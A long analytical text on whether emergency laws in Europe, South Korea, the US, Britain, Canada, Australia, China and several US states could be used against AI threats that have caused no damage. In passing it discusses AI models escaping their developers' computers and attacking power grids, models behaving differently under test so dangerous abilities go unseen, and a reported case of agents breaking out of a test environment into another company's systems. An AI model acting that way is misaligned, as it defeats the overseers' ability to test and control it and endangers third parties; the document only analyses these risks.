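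The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) contains the explicit rule on timing, which allows a state to derogate only when it faces "exceptional and actual or imminent danger which threatens the life of the nation". The danger must affect the whole population, though it may be confined to part of the territory. It must also threaten people's physical integrity, the country's independence or territory, or the basic functioning of institutions that protect rights. Thirty-one experts in international law drew up the principles, which are not a treaty, at a meeting in Siracusa, Italy. AAICJ's *Siracusa Principles*, the edition from the American lawyers' association that initiated the meeting, presents them as a response to governments that had abused emergency clauses.

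A further principle requires each government measure to address an actual, clear, present or imminent danger, and forbids measures imposed "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger". Of the texts discussed here, this comes closest to excluding speculative threats by name. If the only evidence is a forecast that AI agents will be able to shut down a power grid within two years, the danger is potential on any ordinary reading.

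A successful test on a replica grid is harder to classify. The principles require the danger to be actual or imminent, but a danger can be actual before anyone is hurt, as with a gas leak that has not yet exploded. A government could say the same of a model that can already attack a grid, much as Lord Hope treated the terrorist threat as a present emergency. An opponent could reply that a gas leak needs only a spark, whereas a model locked in a laboratory cannot affect a real grid until somebody connects or copies it, or it escapes. The principles do not define "potential", so the text does not settle the disagreement. However, they require courts to interpret derogation clauses restrictively, which favours the narrower view.

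### South Korea's "actual crisis"

South Korea's Constitutional Court was stricter about martial law. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and lifted it the next day after the National Assembly demanded it. The Assembly then impeached him. On 4 April 2025 the court removed him from office by eight votes to none, according to I-CONnect's *South Korean Constitutional Court Upholds Impeachment of President Yoon*.

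Hong (2025), in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, gives an unofficial translation of the key passage. A president may declare martial law only in "an actual crisis that cannot be managed by police power alone", not "merely in anticipation of a possible crisis". The court also found that a president's own sense of crisis is not enough. Hong, a Korean judge, stresses that the court rejected Yoon's claim that he declared martial law only to warn the public.

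Yoon relied partly on harm that had not yet happened. The Korea Herald's *The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, a translation of the verdict read out by the acting chief justice, shows how the court dealt with each of his complaints. The opposition had proposed 22 impeachment motions against officials, but only two of the resulting trials were in progress. It had passed laws he considered harmful, but they had not taken effect. It had cut his budget in committee, but the full Assembly had not voted on the cuts, and the previous year's budget was still in force. If the Assembly had abused its powers, the president could have used ordinary constitutional remedies, such as asking it to reconsider a bill.

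Yoon's other justification resembles an AI threat more closely. He said he wanted to address suspicions of election fraud, and he sent troops to inspect the National Election Commission's computer systems. The court said that suspicions alone were not an immediate and grave crisis. It also noted that the commission said it had dealt with most of its security vulnerabilities before the last general election. The judges therefore found that a possible weakness in important computer systems did not justify martial law. A government with strong test evidence would be in a better position than Yoon, who had only suspicions, but it would still need to show an actual crisis.

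Two earlier rulings addressed whether judges may review emergency acts. The Korea Times (2024) reports that the Constitutional Court held in 1996, in a case about a financial reform by President Kim Young-sam, that it could review a president's act of governance if the act directly violated citizens' basic rights. In 1997 the Supreme Court held that the martial law of 1979 to 1981 was also open to review, because Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo had used it to disrupt the constitutional order.

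The Korean and European tests differ even though both texts, in English, contain the phrase "in time of war". This may be partly because martial law puts soldiers in charge of civilians, and South Korea had lived under military rule. A derogation can be much narrower, and it gives the government no new power under its own law. The 2025 decision shows how the court reads the martial-law clause, Article 77. The separate power to issue emergency economic orders, which would be more useful against an AI company, was not at issue.

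### Timing and proof

Whether a danger must already exist is a separate question from how much evidence the government must produce. A court might, for example, allow governments to act before an attack but insist on detailed proof that someone is preparing one.

The Strasbourg court is lenient on timing and often on proof, but it may be less deferential than its record suggests. In the cases on Northern Ireland and south-east Turkey, nobody disputed that there was an emergency, so the judges' acceptance of it is weak evidence of deference. In the *Greek Case* the complaining states did dispute it, and the government lost. *Dareskizb Ltd v Armenia* (2021) concerned an emergency declared in Yerevan during protests after an election. The judges held that the government had not shown that the protests threatened the life of the nation, even though they were large and might have involved violence.

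Even in *A. and Others*, the British government had to produce evidence. Its witnesses faced cross-examination before the tribunal, which saw both the public and the secret material. The Grand Chamber deferred to a conclusion that other judges had already tested. A government that relied on an AI company's confidential test results without letting any court see them could not expect the same deference.

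In the British tribunal, lawyers called special advocates could see the secret evidence and argue on a detainee's behalf, but once they had seen it, they could not discuss it with the detainee. Nine of them told a parliamentary committee that this seriously hampered their work. An AI company would be better able than the detainees to respond to secret evidence if it came from tests on the company's own model, because the company would know the model and might have run the tests. If the evidence were classified intelligence about who planned to misuse the model, the company would be in much the same position as the detainees.

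The Siracusa Principles are stricter on proof. They put the burden of justification on the state, require a good-faith proclamation based on an objective assessment, and say that the national authorities' judgement "cannot be accepted as conclusive". The Korean court was strict on both questions. It heard 16 witnesses and asked whether the facts objectively justified the president's decision.

Governments should also not assume that their own courts will defer to them just because Strasbourg would. The British attorney general argued that what was needed to protect the public was a matter for political judgement. The House of Lords rejected this argument, and the Grand Chamber agreed. It explained that the margin of appreciation governs relations between national authorities and the international court, and cannot apply in the same way between a government and its own judges.

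A government might prove an AI model's abilities more firmly than Britain proved al-Qaeda's plans, because experts can repeat a laboratory test, perhaps in front of a judge's own adviser. But the test would not show whether anyone intends to use those abilities in an attack or when an attack might come, and better tests of the same abilities would not show this either.

### The four conditions applied to a tested model

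Suppose a European government wants to derogate because a model shut down a replica of a power grid, as in the laboratory case. A search found no ruling on whether such a result can be a public emergency, so applying the *Greek Case* conditions to it is analysis rather than settled law.

The emergency is not actual, since no grid has failed. Whether it is imminent depends mostly on where the model is. If the model exists only on its developer's secured computers, the emergency is probably not imminent, because someone must release or steal the model before anyone could use it at any time without warning. Imminence becomes arguable if the developer has already released the model to the public and its safeguards are easy to defeat, since any user might then launch an attack on any day. It is also arguable if the tests show that the model can break out of its developer's computers by itself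 and tends to attack grids unprompted. Such results would be evidence of both the capability and something like the will that Lord Hope found in the terrorists.

Even then, the comparison with *A. and Others* is imperfect. Al-Qaeda had already killed thousands of people in the United States, so the British government was predicting that a known enemy would repeat a known kind of attack. With the replica grid, the government would be predicting the first attack of its kind. The Grand Chamber did not say that it required an earlier attack elsewhere, but it was ruling on a case in which one had occurred.

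The second condition, effects on the whole nation, is arguable. A laboratory result affects almost nobody, but the Strasbourg judges assessed al-Qaeda's plans by what an attack would do. A long failure of the national grid would affect everyone, and the cases on Northern Ireland and Turkey suggest that a failure confined to one region might be enough. A blackout in one city would be a much weaker case.

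The third condition could arguably be met too, but only by the gravest capabilities. On Lord Hoffmann's view, even many deaths would not be enough if the government and civil society carried on. The Grand Chamber took a broader view, under which the condition might be met by a model that could keep a whole country's grid down for weeks or help someone start a deadly epidemic. The government would have to show that the test result carries over to the real world, because a replica may lack the manual controls, backup equipment and engineers that would limit damage to a real grid.

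The fourth condition is most clearly unmet while one known company holds the model. The government could order the company to keep it offline, inspect its security and forbid its release. The Convention lets states control the use of property in the general interest, so these measures don't usually require derogation. The lack of a statute authorising the order wouldn't be enough to meet the condition, which is that the measures the Convention permits are plainly inadequate, because the Convention permits parliament to pass such a statute. A government might have a better argument if the danger could materialise within hours, before parliament could meet.

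The International Covenant leads to a similar result for a different reason. It contains no general right to property, so an order to switch off a model might not restrict any Covenant right. A government would be more likely to need a derogation if it also wanted to detain researchers, censor technical publications or search large numbers of private computers.

A derogation must meet all four conditions, and the laboratory case probably fails the first and fourth. Both depend on who holds the model. While a single company controls it, an attack is less imminent and ordinary measures are more likely to work. If copies spread to thousands of private computers, an attack could come at any time and an order to one company would achieve little. A government would then have a better legal case for derogating, but doing so might help less in practice, because the government would have to find and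 delete the copies.

Even if the government satisfied all four conditions, it could still lose as Britain did. An order that shut down one company's model but left a rival's equally dangerous model running would invite the objection that it did not address the threat. The government would need a reason for treating them differently, such as evidence that the rival's safeguards worked.

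## Emergency statutes and AI threats that have caused no damage

The American and British governments would both have to look in statutes for emergency powers over AI, in Britain's case because the country has no single constitutional document that could contain an emergency clause. Legislators in both countries have passed many separate laws, each with its own trigger and powers. Some of the widest triggers come with narrow powers, so a president might easily declare an AI emergency but then struggle to do anything useful with it.

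### The undefined American emergency

The National Emergencies Act does not define "national emergency". Under the text in the U.S. Code (2009), the president may declare one where another Act of Congress grants special powers for use during a national emergency. Glass (2025) recounts in *Partisan Emergencies* that a House draft would have required the president to find a declaration essential to defending the Constitution or to the "common defense, safety, or well-being" of the country. A Senate committee removed this wording as "overly broad", but the resulting Act is even broader because it does not require the president to make any particular finding.

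Congress left the limits to other statutes, but many of them are just as loose. Under the Stafford Act, the main disaster-relief law, an emergency exists whenever the president determines that states need federal help to "lessen or avert the threat of a catastrophe". A laboratory finding that a model can shut down a power grid might qualify. However, the act mainly lets the president send money, equipment and staff. The president could use it to supply hospitals with generators before a feared attack, but not to make a company switch off the model.

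The text of the National Emergencies Act, by itself, would allow a president to declare an AI emergency based on a forecast. He would have to publish the declaration, identify the statutory powers he would use, and renew it every year. Congress has ended only one emergency under the Act, the COVID-19 emergency in 2023, and President Biden signed that measure.

Courts have done little to limit emergency declarations either. Glass separates three questions for judges: whether an emergency exists, whether the government's response is constitutional, and whether the emergency is a pretext for something else. He finds that judges willingly ask the second question but avoid the other two, often by treating them as political matters for the elected branches. He wants judges to interpret "national emergency" as they would any other words in a statute. He is concerned about "partisan emergencies",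 where the parties disagree about whether there is an emergency, as they did when Donald Trump declared one in 2019 to fund a border wall. An AI emergency based on a disputed forecast could easily become another partisan emergency. But even a court willing to interpret the term would have little guidance on what it means, because Congress deleted the definition it had drafted.

### Foreign progress in AI as an emergency

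The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) has a more specific trigger. The U.S. Code limits its powers to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy, and the threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. The president must also declare a national emergency over that threat. Glass counts 87 national emergency declarations in 45 years, all but eight of them to impose economic sanctions under IEEPA or related laws.

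Biden used IEEPA for an AI-related threat on 9 August 2023. In Executive Order 14105, *Addressing United States Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2023), he declared a national emergency over progress by "countries of concern" in semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. The annex names only China, along with Hong Kong and Macau. Biden found that progress in these fields would make possible "more sophisticated weapons systems", codebreaking and other uses that could give such countries a military advantage. He also found that some American investments might speed up that progress, because investors often bring managers, contacts and prestige as well as money. He told the Treasury to write rules that ban some investments and require notice of others.

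The order does not mention any attack, incident or test of an AI system. It is based on what foreign governments could do with better technology. Of the four stages, this is closest to a forecast threat, although the progress was already under way. Biden treated that progress as the emergency, without waiting for the harm it might cause. Lord Hope had reasoned similarly about terrorism when he held that a threat could be an emergency before any attack was imminent.

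The emergency is still in force. Trump continued it in 2025 (*House Document 119-81*) and again on 3 August 2026 for another year. The 2026 notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to the Advancement by Countries*, refers to countries that "are exploiting or have the ability to exploit" American investments. Under that wording, a country's ability to exploit them is enough, even if it has not done so. Two presidents from rival parties have therefore treated an unrealised threat involving AI as a national emergency.

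Two older emergencies also deal with technology. Trump declared one in 2019 over foreign involvement in the supply of communications equipment and services. When he continued it in *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026), he cited transactions that "can allow" the exploitation of vulnerabilities. The other began in 2015 and concerns hacking from abroad, which was already doing damage. Biden later used it to justify a precaution against future AI models. A White House (2026) notice lists his general order on AI, Executive Order 14110, among the steps taken under this emergency. The order, which Trump later revoked, told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking.

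A president could not stretch an old emergency in this way without limit, because IEEPA requires a new declaration for "any new threat". The 2015 emergency fits AI-assisted hacking from abroad well, but it does not fit a model that might escape from a laboratory in California.

Executive Order 14105 is good evidence of what presidents think they may do, but weaker evidence of what a court would allow. Its measures were also fairly mild. An AI company that has to shut down its main product would have far more reason to sue than an investor who loses a deal in China.

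IEEPA is also badly suited to a danger from an American company. The government would need to show that the threat came substantially from abroad, perhaps by pointing to foreign spies who were trying to steal the company's model. Even then, IEEPA covers only property in which a foreign country or national has some interest. A president could cut off foreign customers and might be able to use a foreign investor's stake to justify broader restrictions. If Americans owned the company, ran the model and bought its services, IEEPA would give the president little authority over it.

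### What the tariff ruling left open

The Supreme Court took a narrow view of IEEPA's powers in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*. Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and trade deficits, then imposed tariffs on imports from almost every trading partner. On 20 February 2026 the court held, six to three, that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to tax it.

The justices did not decide whether either emergency was real. Trump had described the trade deficits as "large and persistent", which seems inconsistent with an "unusual and extraordinary" threat, but the court could rule on the tariffs without resolving that question. The government had also argued that courts cannot review a declaration at all. Chief Justice Roberts mentioned that argument without ruling on it, in a part of his opinion that only two other justices joined. The Congressional Research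 Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) explains that only the parts with majority support are binding. A president who declared an AI emergency could therefore make the same argument again.

The ruling gives more guidance on what the president could do next. The majority described IEEPA's powers as ways of sanctioning foreigners or "controlling domestic actors engaged in foreign commerce". That description covers blocking a sale of AI chips to a foreign laboratory, but not halting an American company's training run in Texas, at least without some foreign interest in the property.

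Roberts, with Justices Gorsuch and Barrett, also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress for measures of great economic or political significance. They refused to exempt emergency statutes, and Roberts quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". Justice Kagan and two colleagues reached the same result through ordinary interpretation and thought the doctrine unnecessary. Roberts would probably consider shutting down a leading AI company significant enough to require clear authorisation, but a majority did not adopt his view of the doctrine.

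In *Learning Resources and the New Emergency Law*, published in Notice & Comment, Berkeley law professor Elena Chachko describes the case as part of a wider change. She argues that judges used to defer when presidents relied on emergency statutes, but are now more sceptical because presidents have used these statutes against domestic problems and large American companies. In 2020, for example, courts blocked Trump's attempts to ban TikTok and WeChat under IEEPA because the statute exempts informational materials. An AI company might try a similar argument about published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, though the argument would be new.

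Chachko thinks the major questions doctrine is a poor fit for emergency statutes. Emergency measures are nearly always significant, and legislators write these laws broadly because they can't predict every crisis. She proposes "authority-matching" instead. When a president uses a broad emergency law in a new way, a court would ask whether Congress had passed a more specific law on the subject and, if so, presume that the president must follow it. Tariffs imposed under a broad emergency law fail this test because Congress has passed several tariff statutes with their own limits and procedures.

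These two approaches could produce opposite results for AI. If Congress has passed no law about dangerous models, Roberts would probably find that the president lacked clear authorisation. Under Chachko's test, the absence of a specific law would count in the president's favour, because Congress had not set limits for him to evade. (Exports are different, because Congress has legislated on export controls in detail.) Neither approach includes a test of how close the danger is, so other statutes could decide the case however strong or weak the president's evidence of an approaching disaster is.

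### A predicted shortage of electricity

American judges have recently considered whether a future danger can be an emergency, in a dispute over a coal-fired power plant. On 20 January 2025 Trump declared a national energy emergency and told agencies to use their emergency powers to increase energy production. The Energy Department used section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935.

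Section 202(c) lets the Department of Energy order companies to generate power without a presidential declaration. The department itself determines whether an emergency exists because of a sudden rise in demand, a shortage of electricity or generating capacity, or "other causes". National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE* counts 21 of these orders between 1977 and 2024, each in response to a short crisis such as a hurricane or extreme heat. The department has issued 61 in the last two years.

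One of them concerned the J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, whose owner had spent years preparing to close it. According to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), state regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the closure after finding that new sources would more than replace the lost power. A week before the closing date in 2025, the department ordered the plant to remain available for 90 days. It issued another order in August, and its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) restated the finding that "an emergency exists" in parts of the Midwest. Part of the department's case was that data centres needed more electricity, so AI contributed to the alleged emergency only by adding to demand for power.

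The Public Interest Organizations challenging the department's use of the power argued that it covers only "imminent, unexpected shortfalls". At a hearing in May 2026, the judges struggled with the timing. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Debate Energy Emergency Keeping Coal Plants Open* (2026) quotes a question about a serious shortage that "isn't going to happen for a little while". People who want early action on AI raise the same difficulty, because the last good opportunity to prevent a harm may be now even if the harm may be years away.

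On 11 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, vacated the order. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the power "essentially a narrow, last-resort backstop", as Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'* reports. She wrote that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" without support in the statute (quoted in Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The law firm Benesch explains in *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026) that the power covers immediate threats to the grid's reliability, not longer-term supply planning. The department's own regulation was awkward for its case because it defines an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply". On adopting that regulation, the department had said that the power was no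 substitute for prudent planning by utilities.

The ruling leaves room for orders issued before a blackout. One issued as a heatwave approached would still be easy to defend. Campbell was a weak case for the department because the alleged shortage was some way off and the usual authorities had already considered the plant's closure. A forecast that AI agents will be able to attack power grids within two years also concerns a distant threat, and Congress could legislate in the meantime. But the usual authorities may not have considered that threat already, because no American regulator has to approve a frontier model before its developer trains it, whereas Michigan's regulators had examined the plan for Campbell in detail.

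The case also shows that judges may question an agency's claim of an emergency more readily than a president's. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes after a 2024 Supreme Court decision, and Benesch expects them to decide for themselves whether there is a genuine emergency under section 202(c). Trump's declaration of an energy emergency survived, but Ted Kelly, a lawyer for one of the groups that sued, told Grist that the ruling limits what the government can do under the declaration. Grist reported that the administration could ask for a rehearing or go to the Supreme Court.

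### Britain's Civil Contingencies Act

The British definition of an emergency covers threats that have not yet caused damage. Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, an emergency is an event or situation that "threatens serious damage" to human welfare or the environment, or a war or act of terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026) reproduces the list of harms to human welfare, which includes death, injury, damage to property, and disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, and to communications, transport or health services. The event or situation need only be one that "may cause" such harm. The definition does not require a human enemy, so an AI system that escaped by itself could qualify.

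Part 2 of the Act lets the government make emergency regulations, subject to three conditions known as the triple lock:

1. An emergency has occurred, is occurring or is "about to occur".
2. The provisions are necessary and urgent for preventing, controlling or mitigating some aspect or effect of the emergency.
3. The regulations are appropriate and proportionate.

The overlap between the definition and the first condition helps a government act early. If an emergency is a situation that threatens damage, then the emergency is occurring as soon as the threat exists, and "about to occur" allows regulations even before that. A government could argue that a dangerous model on an insecure server is already such a situation. On a narrower reading, a threat is more than a possibility, and a securely stored model does not threaten anyone yet. No judge has had to choose between these readings in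 a dispute over emergency regulations, because no government has used Part 2.

Urgency would be the harder condition to meet in the laboratory case. Ministers would have time to ask Parliament for a law if the company were cooperating and the model were secure, but not if thieves had copied the model and intelligence officers expected an attack that weekend. The precursor incident in the power-grid example would also be a strong case until engineers disconnected the agent. After that, the government would need evidence that another escape was likely, or that copies of the agent were still running.

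A British government that met the conditions would gain much more power than an American president does under IEEPA. Emergency regulations can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including confiscating or destroying property. Ministers could therefore order a company to stop running a model and seize its computers if it refused. Parliament's main protection is that the regulations lapse after seven days unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days at most, although ministers can make new ones. Emergency regulations also cannot amend the Human Rights Act.

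The Cabinet Office describes Part 2 as a last resort and says governments usually rely on emergency laws for particular sectors, such as energy or water. Britain has no such law for frontier AI, so ministers might turn to Part 2 sooner in an AI crisis than in a fuel shortage.

The government is reviewing the Act. In a call for views open from 14 July to 4 October 2026, it asked whether the definition of an emergency matches people's understanding and whether the triple lock is still appropriate. The review also responds to the public inquiry into COVID-19, which recommended considering Part 2 as a temporary framework for the first stage of a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass a more specific law. Such a framework could be useful after a sudden AI escape. The consultation's discussion of emergency powers mentions pandemics but not AI. Any change to the Act would need new legislation.

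### Canada, Australia and China

Canada's Emergencies Act of 1988 has separate triggers for different kinds of danger. A "public welfare emergency" can arise from a "real or imminent" natural disaster, disease, accident or pollution. An AI system's escape might count as an accident, and the government could then requisition property. A "public order emergency" requires a threat to Canada's security, which usually means serious violence for a political, religious or ideological purpose. An AI agent that nobody directed would not easily fit that definition.

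The situation must also be urgent, temporary, and impossible to deal with effectively under any other Canadian law. Justin Trudeau's government declared a public order emergency in February 2022, when protesters blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. A public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold. The Federal Court disagreed in 2024, partly because the police had already dealt with the most dangerous blockade under ordinary law, and the Federal Court of Appeal upheld that ruling in January 2026. Since the courts found that real blockades did not meet the threshold, a laboratory result is unlikely to meet it while ordinary law still works.

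Australia's National Emergency Declaration Act 2020 has an easier timing test. The prime minister must be satisfied that an emergency has recently occurred, is occurring or is "likely to occur", and that it is likely to cause harm of national significance, such as disruption to an essential service. Because "likely" refers to probability, a danger could qualify even if it were months away. A model's test results would be relevant, but the government would also need evidence that someone was likely to misuse the model or that it was likely to escape. But the Act grants little new power. A declaration mainly makes it easier to use powers in other federal laws and to relax administrative requirements.

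China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public-health incidents and public-security incidents that happen suddenly and "cause or may cause" serious harm to society. The harm can therefore be in the future, but an incident must already have happened. The law also provides for warnings before some kinds of incident, at four levels based partly on how urgent the danger is and how much harm it might do. At the higher levels, officials can evacuate people and close premises.

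China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents among the dangers that officials must prepare for. None of the other laws compared here mentions AI. Including these incidents is an important step in planning because officials must assign responsibilities before anything goes wrong. But the plan does not change the legal definition of an emergency, and the Chinese government has many other ways to give orders to a company.

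### American states and "man-made" disasters

US state governors have their own emergency powers, and several states define emergencies or disasters broadly enough to include AI threats. Texas defines a disaster as the occurrence or "imminent threat" of widespread or severe harm from "any natural or man-made cause", and names a "cybersecurity event" as an example. Florida's definition of an emergency covers any occurrence, "or threat thereof", that may result in substantial harm, whether its origin is natural, technological or human. Neither definition requires a foreign source or a human attacker.

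California's definition is especially relevant because OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco. The governor may proclaim a state of emergency over conditions of disaster or of "extreme peril" to people and property. The examples include cyberterrorism and the governor's warning of an earthquake or volcanic prediction, so such a forecast can itself be grounds for an emergency before any earthquake or eruption occurs.

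An AI forecast would not automatically have the same status as an earthquake prediction. The list is open-ended, so a governor could argue that a predicted AI attack is a similar condition. An opponent could answer that legislators mentioned earthquake predictions because a forecast would not ordinarily be enough, and that seismologists have an established way to assess such predictions. The governor would have a stronger case if a model had escaped.

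In a state of emergency, California's governor can use all of the state's police power in the affected area and commandeer private property. These powers may be more useful against a company in San Francisco than anything the president could do under IEEPA. They would not help against a data centre in Texas, and a company would probably argue that federal law or the US Constitution prevents one state from interfering with its national business.

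### The earliest stage each law reaches

The table assumes a grave danger and strong evidence for it. Several entries are open to dispute because few courts have interpreted the wording and none of the rulings described here concerned an AI system.

| Law | Decisive words | Earliest stage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, National Emergencies Act | No definition | Forecast threat | Gives access only to powers in other statutes |
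| United States, IEEPA | "unusual and extraordinary threat" | Forecast threat, as in Executive Order 14105 | The threat must come substantially from abroad |
| United States, Federal Power Act s. 202(c) | "shortage of electric energy", "other causes" | Precursor incident, if it puts the grid in immediate danger | Covers only the electricity supply |
| United Kingdom, Civil Contingencies Act | "threatens serious damage", "about to occur" | Capability shown in tests, if the model is not secure | The need for regulations must be urgent |
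| Canada, Emergencies Act | "real or imminent" accident | Precursor incident | No other law can deal with the danger effectively |
| Australia, National Emergency Declaration Act | "likely to occur" | Capability shown in tests, with evidence that misuse or escape is likely | Grants few new powers |
| China, Emergency Response Law | "cause or may cause" serious harm | Precursor incident, though officials can issue some warnings earlier | An incident must have happened |
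| Texas, disaster law | "imminent threat" from a "man-made cause" | Precursor incident | Applies only within the state |
| California, Emergency Services Act | "extreme peril" | Precursor incident; a forecast clearly counts only for earthquakes and volcanoes | Applies only within the state |

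## Speculative, unrealised and imminent threats

Opponents of early action often call AI threats hypothetical. They may mean that a threat is speculative (the evidence for it is weak), unrealised (it has caused no damage) or not imminent (any damage is a long way off). A threat predicted from the AI systems of 2040 has all three properties, so they are easy to confuse. But each can occur without the other two.

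A threat can be speculative even while damage is under way. For example, a city might lose power and patients might be dying when someone posts anonymously that an AI agent caused the blackout and will attack another city that night. The deaths would be real and the alleged second attack hours away, but the post would be the only evidence that AI was involved.

Suppose police find a stolen AI model on a gang's server, along with a tested plan to shut down the power grid at midnight. This threat is unrealised because nobody has been harmed yet, but it is imminent, and the evidence is too strong to call it speculative.

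A threat can also be distant without being speculative or unrealised. Suppose an AI agent blacked out a city last year, investigators established exactly how, and engineers deleted every copy. The developer intends to build a successor with the same fault five years from now. The damage has happened and the evidence is good, but another attack is years away.

These properties call for different responses. Researchers can strengthen weak evidence by running more tests, and a parliament can use the time before a distant danger to pass a law. But a threat stays unrealised until it causes damage, so a trigger that requires damage rules out prevention, however good the evidence is. Under such a trigger, a government could not declare an emergency over the midnight attack until the power went out.

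### Three meanings of imminence

Many emergency laws avoid that result by accepting imminent danger as grounds for an emergency. Lawyers have used "imminent" in at least three ways, and an AI threat may be imminent in one sense but not in another.

"Imminent" ordinarily means "close in time". *Most significant shift in a generation*, by the human-rights group Rights Watch (UK), argues that an imminent attack is a specific attack in the foreseeable future, and that the threat must be immediate and identifiable. The European Court of Human Rights stretched the meaning when it accepted that an attack could be imminent if it might come any day without warning.

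"Imminent" can also mean "near certain". The International Court of Justice discussed this meaning in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* (1997), a dispute about dams on the Danube that Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build together. In 1989 Hungary suspended work on its part and then abandoned the dam at Nagymaros, arguing that the project would ruin wetlands and endanger the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water.

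Hungary relied on the doctrine of necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking an international obligation. The state must show, among other things, that its action was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The judges readily accepted that Hungary's environment was an essential interest. They also accepted that a peril is a risk, so a state need not wait for material damage before acting.

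But the judges held that "mere apprehension" of a possible peril was not enough. They equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity", but added that a peril might still be imminent, however far off, if it was "certain and inevitable". A dam that was bound to poison a city's water in thirty years could meet this test, although people would not ordinarily call that imminent.

Hungary lost because the dangers it feared were mostly long-term and, more importantly, uncertain. Its own Academy of Sciences had reported that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction at Gabčíkovo finished. Hungary also had other options: it could have dumped gravel into the river to protect the riverbed or, at greater cost, treated the river water before people drank it.

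The ruling suggests how a court might treat an uncertain AI danger, although it concerns disputes between states and does not decide what "imminent" means in a national constitution. Hungary had pressed for new scientific studies, and the judges took this as a sign that it did not know what the dams would do. A government that called for more AI research because nobody understood the danger could likewise weaken its own case. If the same test applied, a government that could prove a slow but unavoidable harm would have a stronger case than one that faced a 30 percent chance of catastrophe next month.

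A third meaning is "the last chance to act". It comes from the law of self-defence, where many lawyers accept that a state may use force shortly before an attack begins. In his 2017 speech *The modern law of self-defence*, UK Attorney General Jeremy Wright explained how Britain decides whether an attack is near enough, drawing on principles by Daniel Bethlehem, a former Foreign Office legal adviser. According to the government's press release, ministers must consider how certain an attack is, how soon it will come and on what scale. They must then ask whether anything else could credibly prevent it and whether this is the "last clear opportunity" to act. An Australian speech later that year, reproduced in DIPublico's *The Right of Self-Defence Against Imminent Armed Attack In International Law*, took a similar approach.

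Supporters of this view apply it especially to terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. Lieber Institute's *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* argues that waiting for such attacks to materialise could be catastrophic, so a state may be entitled to use force in a "last window of opportunity" even if the attack is not close. The argument has some support in the *Caroline* letter, a piece of nineteenth-century American diplomatic correspondence that lawyers still quote on self-defence. Just Security's *The United Kingdom’s “Modern Law of Self-Defence”* points out that the letter uses "instant" and "overwhelming" to describe the necessity of self-defence, not the attack. On that reading, only the need to act has to be immediate.

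Many lawyers reject the last-chance test. Opinio Juris' *The “Last Window of Opportunity” Test Is Not the Law* (2025) argues that the test neither is nor should be the law, in reply to two scholars who had used it to defend Israel's strikes on Iran in June 2025. The Lieber Institute's more cautious *Israel (and the United States) vs. Iran* finds broad agreement only that a state may act on clear evidence that an attack is coming in the reasonably near future.

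The last-chance meaning can justify almost any early action. Most dangers become harder to prevent as they develop, so a government can claim at nearly any moment that its best opportunity is disappearing. The claim is hard to disprove, because if the government acts, nobody sees what would have happened had it waited. The test also does not require the danger to be likely, so a state could meet it even if no attack was coming.

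The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a warning about acting on speculative threats. The United States and its allies cited a future danger from Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Just Security notes that many mainstream international lawyers rejected the preventive rationale for the war, and that the UN Security Council had taken a similar view of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi reactor.

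A mistaken air strike kills people, while a mistaken domestic order to pause an AI model for a week mostly costs money. The last-chance argument is therefore less dangerous when the measure is mild and easy to reverse. It is also safer as one consideration among several, as in Wright's speech, than as a test that can justify action by itself.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments must either act on incomplete evidence or wait for better evidence while the danger may be growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "evidence dilemma". More than 100 experts guided the report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain. It makes no policy recommendations.

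Early measures may prove unnecessary and can cause harm. A rule written for the wrong danger can be a burden for years because officials and companies build their routines around it. But waiting may leave society exposed to a danger it could have prevented. With AI, this choice is difficult because the systems change quickly, while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects.

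The evidence also varies by risk. Bengio and colleagues find robust evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses. For risks from future capabilities, researchers rely more on theory, models of what might happen, and laboratory studies. A government that demanded the same standard of proof for every AI threat would tend to act first on the dangers that have already produced many cases, whether or not they are the worst.

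Waiting does not always produce better evidence. Some models can distinguish tests from real use and behave differently in each, so dangerous abilities could go undetected until after release. A government might learn nothing from another six months of unreliable tests.

Even good evidence can become outdated. The February 2026 report, which covered evidence published before December 2025, stated that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control and leave people no clear way of regaining it. By July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their test environment and into another company's computers. This did not contradict the report, because OpenAI was able to stop them, but a minister who relied on the February assessment in August would have missed an important incident.

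### When acting early is worth the cost

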